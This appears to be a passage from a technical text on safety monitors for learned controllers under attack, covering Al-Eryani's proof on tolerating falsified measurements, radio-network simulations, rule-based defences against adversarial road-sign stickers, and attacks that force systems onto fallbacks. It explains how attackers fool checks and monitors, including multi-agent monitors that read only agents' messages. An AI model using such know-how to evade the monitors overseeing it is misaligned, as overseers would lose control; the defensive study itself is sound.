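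The controller's design also affects how well a system recovers from an attack. In power-grid simulations, attackers took over an actuator to disturb the grid's frequency. A controller that responded to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, while a simpler one left a lasting deviation. Even the better controller allowed temporary deviations, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. Neither controller prevented false sensor readings from having lasting effects.

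Comparing related sensors can help detect false readings. Using data from a working water facility in the United States, Urbina and colleagues found that a model of two closely related signals limited an attacker more than a model of one did. This benefit assumes that the attacker can falsify only one of the two signals. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make all the readings match the model while the plant does something else.

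### How many sensors can be false

Suppose the server hall has three accurate thermometers and an attacker can falsify one of them. The readings are 29, 29 and 23°C. At least two readings are genuine and must agree, so the hall is at 29°C, above its limit of 27°C. If there were only two thermometers, reading 29 and 23°C, the software could not determine which was false. Three thermometers would not be enough if the attacker could make two of them show 23°C, because the software would then accept the false reading.

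Al-Eryani proved a general condition for systems based on Sha's Simplex architecture. To tolerate *q* false measurements, the system must still be able to work out its state after losing any 2*q* measurements. Three thermometers meet this condition for one false reading, because any one of them gives the temperature. If a humidity sensor replaces one thermometer, the condition fails, because losing the other two thermometers would leave only the humidity, which is not enough to work out the temperature.

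In mathematical terms, the system changes from one step to the next as follows:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *w*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ + *a*ₖ

Here *x* is the true state, *u* the commands, *w* outside disturbances, *y* the measurements and *v* their noise. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe how the state develops, how commands affect it and how each measurement depends on it. The attacker adds *a* to the measurements, and *a* can be non-zero for at most *q* of them. The condition is that, whichever 2*q* rows of *C* are deleted, a series of the remaining measurements still determines *x*.

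This is enough because only one state can explain the readings with at most *q* of them false. If two states could, each would rule out at most *q* readings, so all but at most 2*q* would fit both states. But by the condition, those remaining readings fit only one state, so the two states must be the same. The software can therefore determine the true state, and the usual Simplex guarantee applies.

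The condition is also necessary. If it fails, a safe state and an unsafe one may differ in only 2*q* measurements. An attacker who controls half of these can make them match the safe state while the other half still match the unsafe one. No amount of computing power would let the software determine which half is false. If the software may interrupt the primary model only outside the quiet states (the innermost of the three nested sets), it cannot act, because the system may be in a quiet state. This argument assumes that the primary model can drive the system into the unsafe state, which it could not do in a simulated network with too few controls.

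The condition is sufficient only if the measurements have no noise. It can also be relaxed, because the software needs only the quantities that matter for safety. If safety depends only on the average temperature of the hall, for instance, the software does not need the temperature in every corner.

### Tests on a simulated radio network

Al-Eryani applied the condition to a mobile network in which a learned controller moves traffic between cells, the areas that each antenna serves. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker can buy cheaply. Others come from counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot falsify. The simulated network had six cells in a ring, six phone-based measurements and two counters, and it could tolerate one false measurement.

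The next test used two false measurements and no noise. The table compares five ways of deciding when to switch to the fallback, with loads scaled so that a deviation of 1 from the target means overload:

| Rule for switching | Largest deviation | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one possible state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Use an ordinary best-fit estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
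| Switch whenever the possible states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switch when any possible state is too close to overload | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Same, but with an outdated estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The fourth rule considers every state that could explain the readings. Without noise, the true state is always among them, so this rule cannot overlook a danger. It also kept the learned controller in charge for longer than the third rule did. The software estimates the state from a series of readings, but the estimate describes the start of that series, so it must be projected forward to the present. Under the fifth rule, the software failed to do this, and the network became overloaded.

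With a third counter, the counters alone were enough to work out the load in every cell, so the network could tolerate all six phone-based measurements being false at once. With only two counters, it tolerated two false measurements when the counters were neighbours, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that the best positions may differ in other networks, so engineers should calculate them.

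The network also tolerated more false measurements when the safety limit covered less. It tolerated two instead of one when the limit applied to a single cell, and three when the limit applied to the total load. In a larger set of 32 simulated networks, using the total load raised the number in 78 percent of cases, but never in networks where the cells formed a one-way chain.

An assessor should not accept the number of tolerable false measurements by itself. When Al-Eryani estimated the network model from 400 samples, an error of 0.14 percent in the matrix *A* raised the calculated number from one to three, although the real network had not changed. In the estimated model, some states appeared distinguishable even though the differences between them were far too small to measure.

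A safer calculation includes a margin for noise:

*γ* ≥ 2*v̄* / (*τ* − *τ*₀)

*γ* measures how clearly a change in the safety-relevant quantities shows up after the worst possible loss of 2*q* measurements, and *v̄* is the largest expected noise. The fallback takes over when the estimated load reaches *τ*, while the learned controller should be able to run whenever the true load is at or below *τ*₀. In one example, *γ* was 0.913, *τ* was 0.30 and *τ*₀ was 0.20. The system passes with noise of 0.03, which requires a *γ* of at least 0.6, but fails with noise of 0.1, which requires 2.0. At the higher noise level, the fourth rule in the table would still keep the network safe, but it could switch to the fallback unnecessarily.

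These results come from a simplified model in which the attacker always falsifies the same measurements. Still, the proof implies that when learned agents monitor one another, their agreement is not evidence of safety if the monitor reads only their messages and an attacker can influence everything the agents see. In one test with five agents, their reports remained consistent while the largest deviation reached 35 times the overload limit.

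### Making recognition harder to fool

An attacker can mislead a car's camera without touching the car, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) used simple facts about signs to make this harder. The main model recognised 12 types of German road sign. Other learned models detected features such as an octagonal border or the digits "50", and rules connected these features to the signs.

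Each rule has a weight, and the system chooses the sign with the largest total weight. Suppose stickers make the main model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and its prediction has a weight of 2. The border detector still finds an octagon. The rule that an octagonal sign is a stop sign has a weight of 1.5, and the rule that a speed limit sign must be round has a weight of 1. "Speed limit" satisfies neither rule and scores only the 2 from the main model's prediction, while "stop" satisfies both rules and scores 2.5, so the system correctly chooses "stop".

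Gürel and colleagues tested 40 images of stop signs with digitally added stickers. The main model alone recognised 5 percent of them, and the system with rules recognised 87.5 percent. Both recognised every sign without stickers. But the stickers came from earlier research and targeted only the main model, so this result does not show how well the system would resist an attacker who also targeted the feature detectors. The researchers also designed attacks using a model trained to imitate the whole system. The rules helped against these attacks too, but attacking an imitation is a weaker test than attacking the system itself.

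Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, used a stricter measure called certified accuracy. This is the share of test cases in which the answer is correct and no change up to a stated size can alter it. It therefore covers attackers who know all the rules:

| Task | Size of change | Best earlier method | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Recognising words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
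| Recognising road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

For images, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The rules helped a lot with animals and words but added only about one percentage point with road signs. The gain for PDF files is also smaller when measured against another model in the same comparison, which was trained on several tasks at once and reached 53.8 percent. More rules generally helped. In one test with animals, certified accuracy rose from 22.8 percent without rules to 29.2 percent with ten feature detectors and 61.0 percent with all of them. Stickers usually change an image by more than the sizes in the table, so these guarantees would not cover them.

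If the check itself is a neural network, an attacker who knows it can often fool both it and the main model at once. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested such attacks against a learned check of whether the objects in a scene belonged together. In most tests, the attacks evaded the check more than 80 percent of the time.

The protection depends on how hard it is to fool several detectors at once. It cannot depend on keeping the rules secret, because everybody knows that stop signs are octagonal. A map that lists the stop sign would add more protection than another detector using the same image, because stickers on the sign can change the image but not the map.

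### Forcing the system onto its fallback

Even when a check misses nothing, an attacker can exploit its alarms to force a fallback. Web browsers had a similar problem. They used to retry failed connections with older versions of the encryption protocol, because some old servers could not handle newer ones. Someone who could disrupt a connection could therefore force it down to the weakest version that both the browser and the server accepted, even when both supported a better one. In 2014 Google researchers showed, with an attack known as POODLE, that this put private data at risk because many browsers and servers still accepted SSL 3.0, a flawed version from 1996.

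Browser makers responded by removing SSL 3.0. Engineers also added a signal that browsers send when retrying with an older version, so that a server that supports a newer one can refuse. The 2018 version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, adds further protection against tampering with the choice of version.

Removing a weak fallback makes sense in systems other than browsers too, but refusing to fall back is harder there, because a car that ignores a real alarm may crash, while a browser can decline to connect. Al-Eryani concludes that an attacker who can push the system to the switching threshold can force it onto the fallback at will. A good monitor replaces a hidden safety failure with a visible loss of performance, but it cannot prevent that loss.

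The fallback must therefore be good enough to use for a long time. If an attacker keeps the server hall on its thermostat program, the operator pays for more electricity but the servers stay cool. A car that makes an emergency stop at every alarm is far more vulnerable. In the earlier reliability example, the fallback failed once in 1,000 switches. An attacker who forced 100 switches a day would cause a failure about every ten days without getting any dangerous output past the check. When the fallback is an older language model, an attacker may even prefer it, which is another reason to keep its security filters current.

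Urbina and colleagues argue that any automatic response must remain safe even when the alarm is false. Some of them had earlier designed a controller that stopped using its sensors after detecting an attack and estimated the plant's state from its own commands. They focused on ensuring that a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe.

An attacker can also exploit a limit on how often the primary model may return. With the limit of three switches in an hour suggested earlier, an attacker who triggers three false alarms can keep the system on its fallback until a person finds the cause, so someone must be able to investigate quickly.

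That person needs a record of each alarm, with the time, the check that failed, the measurements and the model version. Repeated alarms from one sensor may mean that it is faulty or under attack, and comparing its readings with those from a separate instrument can help to tell which. The record should be stored where neither the primary model nor anyone who has taken control of that model can change it.

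The check also needs measurements that are hard to falsify. Authentication lets software confirm which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way. The network in the water treatment plant had no authentication, so Urbina and colleagues could change readings by connecting their own device. But authentication does not help if the sensor itself is compromised, so the measurements should also come from separate sources. Three thermometers that send their readings through one network device count as a single source if an attacker can take over that device.

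Neither precaution helps if the attacker creates a real problem and the sensors report it correctly. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker whose phones generated extra traffic in one cell. The system coped with up to two additional sessions per period but became overloaded at five. The monitor registered the true load and correctly switched to the fallback, but the fallback could not handle that much traffic.
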